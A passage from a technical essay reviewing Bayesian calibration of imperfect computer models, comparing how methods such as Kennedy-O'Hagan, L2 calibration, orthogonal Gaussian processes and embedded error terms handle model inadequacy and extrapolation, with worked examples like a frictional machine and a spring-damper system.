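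*Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) reworks the example and finds that the informative prior performs well, but objects that such strong conditions on the derivatives of δ are hard to obtain. The alternative it studies also needs outside information. To get exactly 0.65, the analyst has to assume that the simulator's error sums to −0.6035 over efforts from 0.2 to 4. If she assumes that it sums to zero, she gets about 0.574 even if she knows the real curve perfectly. She can measure the total work over that range, so knowing the total error would be equivalent to knowing β.

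Friction is also an unusually easy case, because everyone knows the direction of the error. An expert on a large simulator may not know whether its predictions are too high or too low, let alone at which inputs the error is growing. *Variational Calibration of Computer Models* credits Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan with raising this difficulty themselves for black-box codes, whose inner workings the analyst cannot inspect.

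A weaker assumption may be easier to defend. Nuclear TALENT's *The KOH and BOH frameworks*, a teaching page for nuclear physicists, uses a covariance rule that makes the variance of δ grow with x. This expresses the belief that the theory is more reliable at small x without fixing the direction of its error. Statisticians have proposed several other restrictions that can restore identifiability.

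Even the four conditions on the machine provide limited help with extrapolation, because they concern efforts of 1.5 and below and none determines the size of the error at 6 or 20. O'Hagan says extrapolation needs good prior knowledge of δ outside the range of the data as well as inside it, which he calls "seriously challenging".

### The true parameter does not extrapolate by itself

Even with the true β, an analyst cannot rely on the simulator alone to predict the result at a new effort, as the simple machine example shows.

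| Effort x | Real work | Biased slope, 0.565x | True slope, 0.65x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.317 | 0.283 | 0.325 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 6.5 | 11.3 | 13.0 |

At an effort of 6, the biased slope overpredicts the work by 13% and the true slope by 30%. At 20, the errors are 74% and 100%. The biased slope does better in both cases because it accounts for some of the friction at moderate efforts. But it assumes that friction takes a constant share of the work, while the real share grows with effort, so both slopes eventually predict badly.

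With the true slope, a correct prediction at an effort of 20 would need δ(20) = −6.5. This is 15 times the size of the largest error at efforts between 0 and 4.

The true value is still useful when the simulator's error is smaller under the new conditions than under the old ones. At an effort of 0.5, the true slope gives a prediction that is off by less than 3%, compared with 11% for the biased slope. If an engineer fits new bearings that remove the friction, the machine will deliver 3.9 units at an effort of 6, as the true slope predicts, and the biased slope's prediction will be too low. The true value also helps if a separate experiment or theory supplies the missing friction, because β then doesn't already include part of it. To extrapolate successfully, the analyst needs both θ and a credible account of δ under the conditions where she wants to predict.

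### Why prediction inside the range still works

The method's defenders can reply that many users don't care about θ. These users want predictions within the range they have tested, and the split between θ and δ hardly matters for those predictions.

Suppose the analyst measures the machine exactly at efforts of 1 and 2 and wants to predict its output at 1.5. To keep the arithmetic simple, she draws a straight line between the two values of δ instead of using a Gaussian process. If she believes β is 0.65, the errors at 1 and 2 are −0.031 and −0.118, with a midpoint of −0.075. The simulator gives 0.975 at 1.5, so her prediction is 0.900. If she believes β is 0.50, the errors are 0.119 and 0.182, with a midpoint of 0.150. The simulator gives 0.750, and her prediction is again 0.900. Even an implausible β of 10 leads to the same prediction, while the real value is 0.907.

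At the measured points, δ cancels whatever error a wrong β adds to the simulator's output, and it nearly does so between closely spaced points. In this example, the cancellation is exact with straight lines and approximate with a Gaussian process, where it improves as the points get closer together.

Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, turned this into a theorem. They first consider measurements without noise and a simulator that is fast enough to need no emulator. For δ they use the Matérn family of covariance rules, in which a number ν sets how smooth the functions are. Once the observations are dense enough, the error of the predicted mean at any point in the tested region satisfies

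|prediction − ζ(x)| ≤ C × hᵛ × ‖ζ − η(·, θ)‖

Here h is the largest distance from any point in the region to its nearest observation, and ν is the exponent on h. The last factor measures the size and roughness of the error that δ has to correct at a given θ, and C is a constant that does not depend on θ. If ν is 2, halving h cuts the bound to a quarter. As observations fill the region, h shrinks to zero, and so does the prediction error for every θ that the prior allows. The predictive variance also shrinks to zero.

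With noisy measurements at randomly chosen inputs, the predictions still converge on reality, though more slowly. For ν = 2, their formula implies that ten times as much data cuts the typical error by a factor of about 2.6 with one input and about 2 with nine. The predictive variance for a new measurement converges to the variance of the noise, which no method can remove, so the stated bands eventually have the right width too.

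Tuo and Wu ignored the uncertainty in some hyperparameters, and their proof does not cover the squared exponential covariance function that Kennedy and O'Hagan used. Tuo and Wu do expect predictions to converge under other covariance functions.

The parameter estimate has no such guarantee. In their earlier paper, Tuo and Wu defined the target as the θ that minimises the simulator's average squared error over the tested region, instead of trying to recover a physical value. This target, the L₂ projection, is well defined even when the simulator is wrong. But a simplified version of Kennedy and O'Hagan's method, without noise or a prior on θ, does not generally converge to it. The method converges to the θ that minimises a different measure of error, derived from the covariance rule for δ. This measure penalises the error's roughness as well as its size. Two analysts with the same unlimited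 data but different covariance rules can therefore reach different values of θ while agreeing on every prediction in the region.

For the simple machine, the L₂ projection is 0.565 on efforts from 0.1 to 4 and 0.529 on efforts from 2 to 6. O'Hagan obtained these same values as limits when he left out δ. He counts them as wrong, but they are right by Tuo and Wu's definition. *Efficient Calibration for Imperfect Computer Models* (2015) adopts the same definition, and in its numerical comparison ordinary least squares beat Kennedy and O'Hagan's method. An analyst can accept these values if they only want a simulator that performs well on average in the tested region, but not if they want to know what the machine would do without friction.

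Tuo and Wu also find that calibrating a simulator does not make predictions converge any faster than interpolating the measurements without one. A good θ leaves a smaller and smoother function for δ to fit, but this reduces the error only by a constant factor. That reduction can be very valuable when there are only a couple of dozen measurements, as at Tomsk. Given enough data, however, the predictions would be accurate even with a poor simulator, so their accuracy would not be evidence that the simulator is sound.

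All of this depends on having observations around the point of interest. Even with ten thousand observations at efforts between 0 and 4, an effort of 6 is still two units outside the tested range. If δ has returned to its prior mean of zero at that effort, slopes of 0.565 and 0.65 give predictions half a unit apart, although their predictions with δ included agree almost perfectly everywhere the machine has run.

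## Ways to constrain the inadequacy term, and whether they rescue extrapolation

Statisticians have proposed several restrictions on δ that single out one value of θ. These would determine which of the machine's two slopes to choose, but not necessarily how large δ is outside the tested range.

### L₂ calibration

The simplest remedy defines θ as the value that brings the simulator closest to reality over the tested range:

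θ* = the θ that minimises ∫ (ζ(x) − η(x, θ))² dx

Tuo and Wu's L₂ projection is the value of θ that minimizes the L₂ distance between the model's output and the real process. If only one value achieves this minimum, unlimited measurements would determine it, but it can still be far from the true value of the physical constant that θ is named after.

Plumlee (2017), in *Bayesian Calibration of Inexact Computer Models*, gives the example of a ball thrown downwards from a height of 8 with initial velocity v₀ = −1, under gravity g = 10 and air resistance. The simulator ignores air resistance and predicts a height of 8 + v₀x − gx²/2 at time x. Between times 0 and 1, its predictions are closer to the real path with v₀ = −1.5 and g = 6 than with the true values. The heights below come from Plumlee's equations.

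| Time | Real height | Closer fit (v₀ = −1.5, g = 6) | True values (v₀ = −1, g = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.43 | 6.50 | 6.25 |
| 1 | 3.52 | 3.50 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.14 | −1.00 | −4.75 |

A gravity of 6 is the better choice for predicting heights up to time 1, but it is 40% below the true value. At time 1.5 the real ball is still in the air, but the model puts it below the ground with either a gravity of 6 or the true values, and further below with the true values.

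The analyst also has to decide what "closest" means. In another of Plumlee's examples, the simulator is θx and reality is 4x + x sin 5x, for x between 0 and 1. The best θ is about 3.6 if only errors in the curve's height count, and about 3.2 if errors in its gradient count as well. Neither value is more correct, because this simulator has no physical constant to recover.

### The orthogonal Gaussian process

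L₂ calibration supplies a target for θ, but Kennedy and O'Hagan's prior on δ takes no account of it. Plumlee changes the prior so that it does. At the closest fit, a small change in θ cannot reduce the squared error, so the derivative of that error is zero:

∫ (∂η/∂θ) δ(x) dx = 0

Two functions are orthogonal when the integral of their product is zero, so the condition requires the inadequacy to be orthogonal to the simulator's sensitivity to θ. The condition holds only if the best θ lies inside the range the analyst allows, not at its edge.

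To impose the condition, Plumlee starts from any covariance rule r and subtracts a term:

r_θ(x, x′) = r(x, x′) − h(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ h(x′)

Here h(x) is the covariance between δ(x) and the integral in the condition, and H is the variance of that integral. The new prior comes from the usual Gaussian process update, treating "the integral equals zero" as the observation. Every function drawn from this prior therefore satisfies the condition.

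For the falling ball, Plumlee used eight noisy height measurements at times between 0.1 and 1. With Kennedy and O'Hagan's prior, simulator curves drawn from the posterior stayed widely scattered even when the noise had a standard deviation of only 0.05. With the orthogonal prior, their spread narrowed until they were hard to distinguish from the real path.

The method can also account for missing measurements at the end of the declared range. In the θx example, the measurements stopped at 0.8 although the range ran to 1. With plentiful data up to 0.8, a fit without δ would settle near 4.05. The orthogonal posterior was centred near the correct target of 3.6 and was somewhat wider. The method requires extra computation, since the analyst needs the simulator's sensitivity to θ and has to approximate the integrals with a sum over sampled inputs. Plumlee found no repeatable rule for how many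 samples to take.

But for a physical parameter, the orthogonality condition can rule out the true value. In the simple machine, the sensitivity to β is x, so the condition becomes ∫ xδ(x) dx = 0. At the true slope of 0.65, friction makes δ negative at every effort, so the integral cannot be zero. Kennedy and O'Hagan's prior gives such an error low probability, but the orthogonal prior gives it none, which moves the estimate to 0.565.

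### The scaled Gaussian process

In 2018, Gu and Wang proposed a softer restriction, a prior that favours small values of the inadequacy's total size, Z = ∫ δ(x)² dx. Calibration then favours parameter values with which the simulator fits as much of the data as possible, and δ accounts for the rest.

Yuchi, Grosskopf and colleagues (2026), in *Discrepancy Modeling with Intermediate Variables*, use a version that replaces the integral with a sum over N constraint points. The correlation matrix of δ at the measured inputs becomes

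R = R_η − r_Cᵀ (R_C + (N/λ) I)⁻¹ r_C

where R_η contains the original correlations between measured inputs, R_C those between constraint points, and r_C those between the two sets. I is the identity matrix, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The formula is the same as the one for updating a Gaussian process after noisy measurements. It treats the inadequacy as if somebody had measured it at every constraint point and found zero each time, with a noise variance proportional to N/λ. A λ near zero leaves the original prior almost unchanged, and a large λ forces δ towards zero.

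If there is one constraint point, λ is 3 and the prior standard deviation of δ is 1, the constraint reduces that standard deviation to 0.5 at the point. The standard deviation is 0.85 one length scale away and 1.00 three length scales away, so the constraint has no effect at the larger distance.

The orthogonal process's constraint fades in the same way, which affects extrapolation. Both methods restrict δ inside the tested range, but far outside it δ returns to its original prior, as in Kennedy and O'Hagan's method. The prediction there is the simulator's output at roughly the closest-fitting θ.

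Like the orthogonal process, the scaled process also has difficulty with physical parameters. Li and Xiong note that later theory shows that its estimate converges to the L₂ value under suitable conditions. Yuchi and colleagues acknowledge that, in the simple machine example, their method would favor a slope that makes the simulator pass through the data over the correct slope.

### Discrepancy decomposition

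Xiong and two co-authors aim for the physical value itself. They write the gap between reality and the simulator at any trial θ as

δ(x, θ) = α(x) + β(x)(θ − θp)

where θp is the true physical value. The term α(x) is the error that remains at θp, which is the inadequacy in Kennedy and O'Hagan's sense. The function β(x), unrelated to the machine's slope, describes how the gap changes as θ moves away from θp.

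The split alone does not identify θp, because a different θp can go with a different α(x). The method therefore fixes the total of α over some region Ω of the tested range:

∫ α(x) dx = c, with the integral taken over Ω

For each θ, the simulator has a total error over the region Ω, in which positive and negative errors cancel. The physical value of θ is the one for which this total equals the constant c. A simulator with several parameters needs a region and a constant for each parameter, and changes in different parameters must have distinguishable effects on the totals.

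The analyst has to choose c before seeing the data. Every choice makes θp identifiable, so identifiability is not evidence that the estimate is right. In the simple machine, for example, a total of zero gave a slope of about 0.574 instead of 0.65.

Li and Xiong suggest a prior mean of zero for the inadequacy term when no prior information is available. This assumes that a simulator with the correct physical constants overpredicts as much as it underpredicts. That is reasonable for an error that fluctuates around zero, but leaving out friction, air resistance or leakage shifts the predictions in one direction. An analyst who has left out such an effect should expect the default to be wrong, and needs to know roughly how large the effect is to correct it.

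The decomposition also assumes that the gap changes in proportion to θ − θp. Li and Xiong relax this in their Bayesian extension by adding a term (θ − θp)² ω(x, θ), where ω is another unknown function with a Gaussian process prior. They require ω to average to zero over each Ω so that it does not interfere with the constraint on α. The prediction at a new input is η(x, θp) + α(x), averaged over the posterior.

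### How well the extension recovers parameters

In their main test, Li and Xiong let reality be 2.5x + sin(2πx) for x between 0 and 1 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The simulator was θx + cos(πx)[(θ − 2.5)² − 1/3]. The true θ was 2.5, and its prior was uniform from 1.5 to 3.5. They repeated the test 50 times for each number of measurements. The table gives the root-mean-square error in θ, calculated from the mean squared errors they report.

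| Method | 11 measurements | 31 measurements | 61 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy and O'Hagan | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| L₂ calibration | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Decomposition | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.028 |
| Bayesian decomposition, no extra term | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.028 |
| Bayesian decomposition with extra term | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.011 |

L₂ calibration does badly because it targets a different value of θ, about 1.7 here. The decomposition does well partly because the default constant happens to be exactly right. At the true θ, the simulator's error is sin(2πx) + cos(πx)/3, which integrates to zero from 0 to 1.

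The estimate in the last row is more accurate than the measurements alone can explain. Even if the simulator's error were known exactly and only the slope had to be estimated from 11 readings, the best unbiased estimate would have a standard error of 0.1/√Σx² = 0.1/√3.85 = 0.051. The extended method's error was a fifth of that, and it did not shrink when the number of readings rose to 61. The extra information about θ must have come from the priors or from the form of the simulator.

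The design of the tests may explain this result. In all five synthetic examples, the true parameter lies at the midpoint of the prior range. In four of them, the simulator's curvature in θ is also centred on the true value, like the term (θ − 2.5)² above. A method drawn towards the centre for either reason would score well without learning much from the data. Moving the true value towards one end of the range would show whether this happened.

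Another of Li and Xiong's tests supports the same conclusion. The true θ was 2 and the correct constant was −11/30, but they also ran the method with a constant of zero, which implies a θ of 1.82 under the method's own assumptions. The estimates still stayed near 2, with a root-mean-square error of 0.013. Li and Xiong interpret this as robustness to a wrong constant. But their proof of identifiability relies on that constant, so an estimate that barely responds to it must depend on something else.

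They also show where the simpler decomposition fails. In an example with adjustable curvature, its error in θ rose to 0.19 at the strongest curvature, compared with 0.02 for Kennedy and O'Hagan's method. The extension's error stayed below 0.011 at every setting. The extra term may well help when a simulator's response to θ is strongly curved, even if these tests exaggerate how much.

### Does the true parameter make extrapolation reliable?

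Li and Xiong argue that recovering the physical parameter makes extrapolation reliable. To test this, they fitted the main example to data on [0, 1] and predicted reality on [−1, 2]. They compared the extension only with L₂ calibration. Both methods fitted the tested range well, but the extension predicted reality more closely outside it.

The result depends on the kind of error chosen. A sine wave never exceeds 1, however large x gets, while the effect of a wrong slope grows in proportion to x. In any example with a bounded error like this, the true slope will eventually predict better than a wrong one. An error that grows faster than x gives the opposite result.

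The table below compares the two cases using a simpler simulator, θx, and a true slope of 2.5. Both errors integrate to zero over [0, 1], so the default constraint is correct and recovers the true slope in both cases. The predictions leave out the fitted α(x). With Li and Xiong's correlation length of 0.35, the correlation between x = 1 and x = 2 is about 0.0003, so the error learned from the data has practically no influence at x = 2.

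| Error at the true slope | x | Reality | True slope | Closest-fit slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sin(2πx) | 2 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| sin(2πx) | 5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 10.1 |
| 1/3 − x² | 2 | 1.3 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| 1/3 − x² | 5 | −12.2 | 12.5 | 11.3 |

With the growing error, the true slope predicts worse than the closest-fitting one, and both are useless by x = 5. The falling ball and the simple machine behave the same way. Recovering the parameter makes extrapolation reliable only if the simulator's error stays small in the new conditions. Constraining the total error inside the tested range cannot guarantee that.

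### The mirror data

The industrial test uses 100 measurements of how much extreme ultraviolet light a layered mirror reflects after heating at 250 to 500 degrees for varying times. The simulator is a formula for how heat makes the layers diffuse into one another. Its two parameters describe how strongly a barrier layer blocks the diffusion and how sensitive the diffusion is to temperature.

Li and Xiong fitted five methods to the measurements at 400 degrees and below, then predicted those above 400. Bayesian projected calibration, which appears in the table, also aims for the L₂ value.

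| Method | Root-mean-square error in reflectance | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian decomposition with extra term | 0.011 | 100% |
| Orthogonal Gaussian process | 0.023 | 60% |
| Bayesian decomposition, no extra term | 0.028 | 100% |
| Kennedy and O'Hagan | 0.030 | 97.5% |
| Bayesian projected calibration | 0.113 | 0% |

The extension's error was less than half that of its nearest rival. This result is better evidence than the synthetic tests, because nobody chose the form of the mirror's error to suit the method. Kennedy and O'Hagan's original method was less accurate, but its intervals covered almost all the measurements. The extension's 90% intervals covered all of them, which suggests they were too wide.

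The true parameters are unknown, so the result does not show that the extension found them. Li and Xiong treat the accurate extrapolation as indirect evidence that it did, then conclude that recovering the parameters explains the accuracy. The other rows do not clearly support that explanation. Bayesian projected calibration and the orthogonal process both target a closest-fitting θ, but one had five times the error of the other, so targeting the wrong θ cannot by itself explain the poor result in the last row.

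The choice of regions may also have helped. Li and Xiong required the average error to be zero both between 250 and 375 degrees and between 375 and 400. The narrow upper band forces the simulator to match reality, on average, right next to the temperatures they wanted to predict.

The test also covers only one material and one split of the data, and the company that supplied the measurements had them altered for confidentiality. The simulator leaves out abrupt structural changes caused by the release of stress. If such a change began at a higher temperature, measurements taken at lower temperatures would not reveal it.

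### Making the error depend on something that stays in range

All the methods so far treat the inadequacy as a function of the inputs, so they have no nearby data for estimating the error at an input far from those tested. Simulators often compute intermediate quantities, and the error may depend more directly on one of these. For example, a bridge may be longer than any that engineers have tested, while the stress in its joints is within the tested range. If the simulator's error comes from how it models joints, past errors at similar stresses are relevant to the new bridge.

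Yuchi and colleagues build this idea into the equation:

z = η(x, θ) + δ(ν(x, θ)) + ε

where ν stands for the chosen intermediate variables. They applied it to the binding energies of atomic nuclei, the energy needed to pull a nucleus apart into its protons and neutrons. The inputs are the numbers of protons and neutrons, and the simulator has 12 calibration parameters. They fitted it to 75 nuclei, using 500 sets of simulator runs to build the emulator.

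They tried 26 intermediate variables one at a time, then combined those that reduced the error on the 75 nuclei. The best pair was the direct and exchange Coulomb energies, which describe the electrical repulsion between protons and a quantum correction to it. Adding a third variable brought no further improvement. They used the scaled process for δ, with 64 constraint points spread over the space of the two energies.

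They then predicted the binding energies of 885 nuclei for which the values were already known. The root-mean-square error was 1.59 MeV, compared with 1.82 MeV without an inadequacy term. Fitting the simulator first and then fitting δ to the residuals gave an error of 1.80 MeV.

The joint fit therefore reduced the error by about 13%, but the comparison does not show how much of this came from the intermediate variables. The sequential fit used the same two variables and was barely more accurate than applying no correction. Yuchi and colleagues do not report a comparison with δ as a function of proton and neutron numbers, which would have tested the idea directly. They also report no coverage for the 885 predictions, so the test gives little evidence about whether the stated uncertainties were right.

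The approach relies on two assumptions. One is that systems with the same ν have similar errors, even if they differ in every other way. If the bridge's length causes errors that do not show up in joint stress, the correction will not account for them. The other is that ν stays within its tested range. Yuchi and colleagues warn that extrapolating in the space of intermediate variables can also make predictions worse. An analyst can at least check whether ν stays in range by running the simulator for the new system, but this is the same simulator whose errors she is trying to correct.

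### Setting the size of the error by judgement and experiment

The statistician Michael Goldstein and his colleagues set the size of δ by asking where the error could come from. They divide the error into internal discrepancy, which analysts can estimate by experimenting on the simulator, and external discrepancy, which comes from limitations that no experiment on the simulator can reveal.

To estimate the internal part, the analyst varies what the simulator normally holds fixed. She might let a constant drift over time, disturb the starting conditions or replace one approximation with another. The spread of the resulting outputs indicates how much those choices matter. For the external part, she asks experts how wrong even the best version of the simulator could be. If she judges the two parts independent, she adds their variances.

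Unlike a fit to measurements, these experiments can take place at the untested input. Suppose the engineer suspects that the simple machine's conversion rate changes with effort. She replaces βx with βx(1 + kx) and gives k a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.03 per unit of effort. With β at 0.65, the standard deviation of the output is 0.65 × 0.03 × x².

| Effort | Simulator | Internal standard deviation | Real work |
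|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 3.9 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 13.0 | 7.8 | 6.5 |

The real work is now within 1.4 standard deviations of the prediction at every effort. If experts add an external standard deviation of 10% of the output, the total standard deviation at an effort of 20 rises only from 7.8 to 7.9. Such a wide prediction may be of little use to a designer, but it shows that she cannot rely on the simulator at that effort.

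The figure of 3% is still a judgement. At 0.5%, the standard deviation at an effort of 20 would be 1.3, and the real value would be five standard deviations from the prediction. Measurements at efforts up to 4 could show that 0.5% is too small, because the error of 0.43 there would be more than eight times the allowance. They could not reveal a disturbance that appears only at high efforts, and the experiments could not reveal the effect of a factor that nobody thought to vary.

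### Not extrapolating the inadequacy at all

Wu and colleagues recommend including the inadequacy term δ during calibration but omitting it when predicting under new conditions, where they run only the simulator over the posterior for θ. They note that the best-fitting θ may differ from the real one, but they treat the two as the same because, they say, nobody can learn the real value.

This avoids applying a correction where it may not hold. A simulator that was 0.8 too low at the last tested input may be too high slightly beyond it, and adding the fitted δ would then make the prediction worse.

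Far from the data, though, following the advice to drop δ changes the prediction little, because a zero-mean δ no longer corrects the simulator there. In the illustrative calculation for the simple machine, dropping δ would only narrow the prediction at an effort of 20 from 11.3 ± 1.1 to 11.3 ± 1.0. It would also remove the only allowance for the simulator's error, in conditions where nobody has checked the simulator. An analyst who follows the advice still has to replace that allowance, using physical knowledge of the new conditions or experiments like Goldstein's.

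## Putting the error inside the model to reach unobserved quantities

A model-inadequacy term added to one of a simulator's outputs describes the error in that output only. In a simulation of the aorta, for example, correcting the predicted width leaves the error in the wall stress unknown. Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues (2014), in *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities*, propose placing the error term inside the model, in the component that causes the error. The term then affects both the width and the stress, so measurements of one provide information about the other.

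### Why an output correction does not carry over

The engineer's spring illustrates the difficulty. She hangs 10 kg on it, expects a stretch of 20 mm and gets 22 mm. She wants to know the period, which is the time the weight takes to bob up and down once, but she can't time it. For an ideal spring, the period is 2π√(s/g), where s is the stretch due to the weight and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the extra 2 mm arose because the spring is softer than she thought, the period is 0.298 seconds instead of 0.284, but if the hook slipped by 2 mm as she loaded it, the period is still 0.284 seconds.

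The stretch needs the same 2 mm correction in both cases, but the period needs a 5% correction if the spring is soft and none if the hook slipped. She can't tell which applies from a correction fitted to the stretch. She has to decide what caused the error, and if she attributes it to the spring's stiffness, she has put the error inside the model.

Oliver and colleagues describe the general case with a trusted theory R, such as Newton's laws, which determines the state u of a system under conditions r. The theory leaves some quantity open, such as the force a particular spring exerts, so the modeller supplies a less reliable formula for it, τ_m, which they call an embedded model. The observed quantity y and the quantity of interest q both follow from the state u.

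| | Error added to the outputs | Error inside the component |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | R(u, τ_m; r) = 0 | R(u, τ_m + ε_m; r) = 0 |
| Observed quantity | y = Y(u, τ_m; r) + δ_y | y = Y(u, τ_m + ε_m; r) |
| Quantity of interest | q = Q(u, τ_m; r) + δ_q | q = Q(u, τ_m + ε_m; r) |

If the analyst adds an error term to each output, measurements of y determine δ_y, but she has no data for δ_q because nobody has measured q. She could guess its size from experience, but she couldn't test the guess. If she puts the error inside the component instead, a single term ε_m changes the state of the system and therefore both y and q. Measurements of y then constrain ε_m, and she can use the theory to calculate the resulting uncertainty about q.

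This embedded inadequacy is again a probability distribution, and its form depends on the problem. Oliver and colleagues give no general recipe for it and list this lack among the main obstacles to using their method.

Embedding the error also helps keep predictions physically possible. Sargsyan, Huan and Najm (2018), in *Embedded Model Error Representation for Bayesian Model Calibration*, point out that a correction to the output can violate laws that the simulator obeys. For example, it might make the amount of a chemical negative. According to *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025), modellers have embedded error terms in models of climate, fluid dynamics and groundwater. In the groundwater models, the extra terms represent unknown wells or leaks.

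### Two conditions for extrapolating

A prediction outside the data needs further justification even when the error term is inside the model. Oliver and colleagues require that the surrounding theory be reliable under the new conditions and that each embedded model be used only within the range where it has been calibrated and tested. They call a trusted theory with less reliable components embedded in it a composite model.

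The two requirements are compatible with extrapolation because a component has its own inputs, which can stay within the tested range when the whole system does not, as the joint stresses do in the untested bridge. The formula for how a building's steel deforms, for example, depends on the local strain and temperature, not on the building's shape. Yuchi and colleagues also relied on this, but their correction applied only to the binding energy.

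The simple machine with friction shows what happens when a component is used outside its tested range. Suppose an analyst puts the error into the conversion rate β and lets it vary enough to cover the machine's efficiency at efforts from 0 to 4. Those efficiencies average 0.59, with a standard deviation of 0.03. At an effort of 20, she would predict 11.9 ± 0.6 units of work. The real figure is 6.5, more than eight standard deviations away and an even worse miss than in the earlier illustration with an output-level error. Efficiency depends on effort, so an effort of 20 is outside the tested range for the component as well as for the machine.

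To check the range, the analyst solves the composite model for the new conditions and looks at the inputs each component receives. This is easy for steel, because engineers know that strain and temperature matter. For many other components, according to Oliver and colleagues, nobody has yet worked out which variables define the range. The requirement for a trusted theory can be even harder to meet outside physics. For instance, a trend curve drawn through AI test scores has no obvious counterpart to Newton's laws.

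### Calibration, validation and predictive assessment

Oliver and colleagues divide the work into three steps. Calibration uses Bayes' rule to estimate the parameters of the embedded models together with those of their error terms. Validation checks whether the measurements, including those used to fit the model, are plausible outcomes of the calibrated model. Predictive assessment evaluates whether those checks were relevant to the quantity of interest.

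For validation, they calculate a credibility measure γ for each measurement. It is the probability, according to the model, of a result less likely than the one that occurred:

γ = 1 − (probability inside the smallest highest-density region that contains the measurement)

A highest-density region contains the most probable values, and it may consist of separate pieces if the distribution has several peaks. For a normal distribution, γ is 0.32 for a measurement one standard deviation from the prediction and 0.003 for one three standard deviations away. Oliver and colleagues suggest treating the data as implausible if γ falls below a threshold such as 0.05 or 0.01. They measure probability density relative to a reference distribution so that the result does not depend on, for example, whether the data were recorded as a frequency or a period.

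A model that passes may still be wrong about q. If q depends strongly on a parameter that none of the measurements constrain, the prediction depends on the prior for that parameter. This is acceptable for the speed of light but not for the rate of a poorly understood chemical reaction. The analyst checks how sensitive q is to each parameter, embedded model and error term, whether the validation measurements were sensitive to them too, and whether every component stays within its range. Even a trustworthy prediction may be too imprecise for the decision that depends on it.

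The available experiments often form what engineers call a validation pyramid. The base consists of cheap, well-controlled experiments on single components, such as measuring a fluid's viscosity in a viscometer. Experiments higher up involve several components at once, and those at the top involve whole systems similar to the one of interest. The experiments at the base supply most of the calibration data because they are numerous and isolate one component at a time. Those near the top are fewer and noisier, but they test whether the components still work when combined.

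A component can pass every test at the base and then fail in the full system. For example, a laboratory that studies a fluid only at room temperature won't discover that the fluid thins as it heats up. A test of the full system could reveal the problem, but only if the measured quantity is sensitive to the fluid's viscosity.

### The spring, mass and damper

Oliver and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on a simulated weight attached to a spring and a damper, a device that resists motion. The trusted theory is Newton's second law:

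mass × acceleration = −kx − c × velocity

The two embedded models give the spring's force as −kx and the damper's as −c × velocity, where x is the weight's position. The weight starts at rest at x = 4. In the invented system that serves as the truth, k is 3, but c isn't constant, because movement warms the fluid in the damper and weakens the damping.

The modeller has eight readings of position after release for a mass of 1 and eight for a mass of 2, all with noise of standard deviation 0.01. She wants to predict the maximum velocity for a mass of 5, so both the quantity and the condition are new. Oliver and colleagues considered three states of knowledge.

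If the modeller believes that both formulas are exact, she includes no error term. Fitting the mass-1 readings gives very narrow posteriors around 2.95 for k and 0.8 for c. But at several points, including times 2, 6 and 8, γ is about 10⁻⁶ or lower, equivalent to misses of roughly five standard deviations. The misses are small compared with the swings, but measurement noise cannot explain them. Oliver and colleagues reject this model for prediction because the modeller cannot estimate how large its error will be at a mass of 5.

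Suppose instead that she knows the damping formula is faulty but doesn't know why. Oliver and colleagues refuse to extrapolate in this case, however well the model fits. She could let c vary enough to match the readings at a mass of 1, but she would have no reason to expect that much variation to be enough at a mass of 5.

In the last case, she has noticed that the damper gets warm. She now gives c a log-normal distribution, which allows only positive values, and estimates its centre and spread from the data. The spread represents how much c has to vary to account for the readings, so it would not shrink to zero even with unlimited data.

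The warmth also gives her a reason to extrapolate. A heavier weight swings more slowly, so the damper converts energy into heat at a lower rate and its temperature varies less. If heating makes c vary, c should vary less as the mass increases, so a spread fitted at a mass of 1 should be more than wide enough at a mass of 5.

With this error term, γ never falls below about 0.4 for either the mass-1 readings or the mass-2 readings, which the fit did not use. To test the heating hypothesis, Oliver and colleagues fitted the model separately to the mass-2 readings. The standard deviation of c in the best-fitting distribution fell from 0.041 to 0.023, as the hypothesis predicts. They then predicted the maximum velocity for a mass of 5, and the true value had a reasonable probability under the model.

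### How demanding the test was

The case for extrapolating to a mass of 5 depends on one comparison between two masses, each with eight readings. Doubling the mass should roughly halve the heating, so it is encouraging that the spread fell to 56% of its earlier value. But other causes could produce a similar fall. If the damping depended on speed rather than temperature, c would also vary less for a heavier, slower weight. The comparison supports the claim that the spread shrinks between masses of 1 and 2, but extending that claim to 5 relies on the heating hypothesis.

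Oliver and colleagues also knew that heating caused the model's error, because they had included it in the simulated system they used as the truth. A modeller working with a real damper might notice that it gets warm and wrongly attribute the error to heating.

The maximum velocity is also easy to predict, because it depends little on the faulty component. For a mass of 5 and a k of 3, lowering c from 1.0 to 0.8 raises the maximum velocity only from 2.57 to 2.66. The weight reaches its top speed during the first swing, before the damper has removed much energy, so the prediction relies mainly on Newton's law and the spring.

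Even the rejected model would have come close, since solving its equation with the fitted values gives a maximum velocity of about 2.63, compared with about 2.61 for the true system. Its very narrow interval would probably have excluded the true value, which supports Oliver and colleagues' decision to reject it. But when an inadequate model is off by only about 1%, predicting the maximum velocity correctly provides little evidence about the error term. The size of the swings after 40 units of time, or about five full cycles, would have been much harder to predict, because the same change in c alters it by a factor of 2.2.

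The high values of γ suggest that the intervals were too wide. If a model's uncertainty is right, γ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so about six of the 16 readings should have a γ below 0.4, but none did. If the readings were independent, the probability of this would be about 0.03%. The true probability is higher because each set comes from a single motion and the fit used half the readings, but the pattern is still hard to reconcile with intervals of the right width.

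The prior may be partly responsible. It favours a standard deviation of around 0.37 for the logarithm of c, while the best fit to the mass-1 readings implies about 0.05. With only eight readings, the prior can still raise the estimate.

Oliver and colleagues intended the prediction to be conservative, which may suit a safety decision. But a threshold on γ rejects only overconfident models, so a modeller could pass it by making the error term very large. She would have to check the intervals' coverage to find out whether they are too wide.

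### An error term for burning hydrogen

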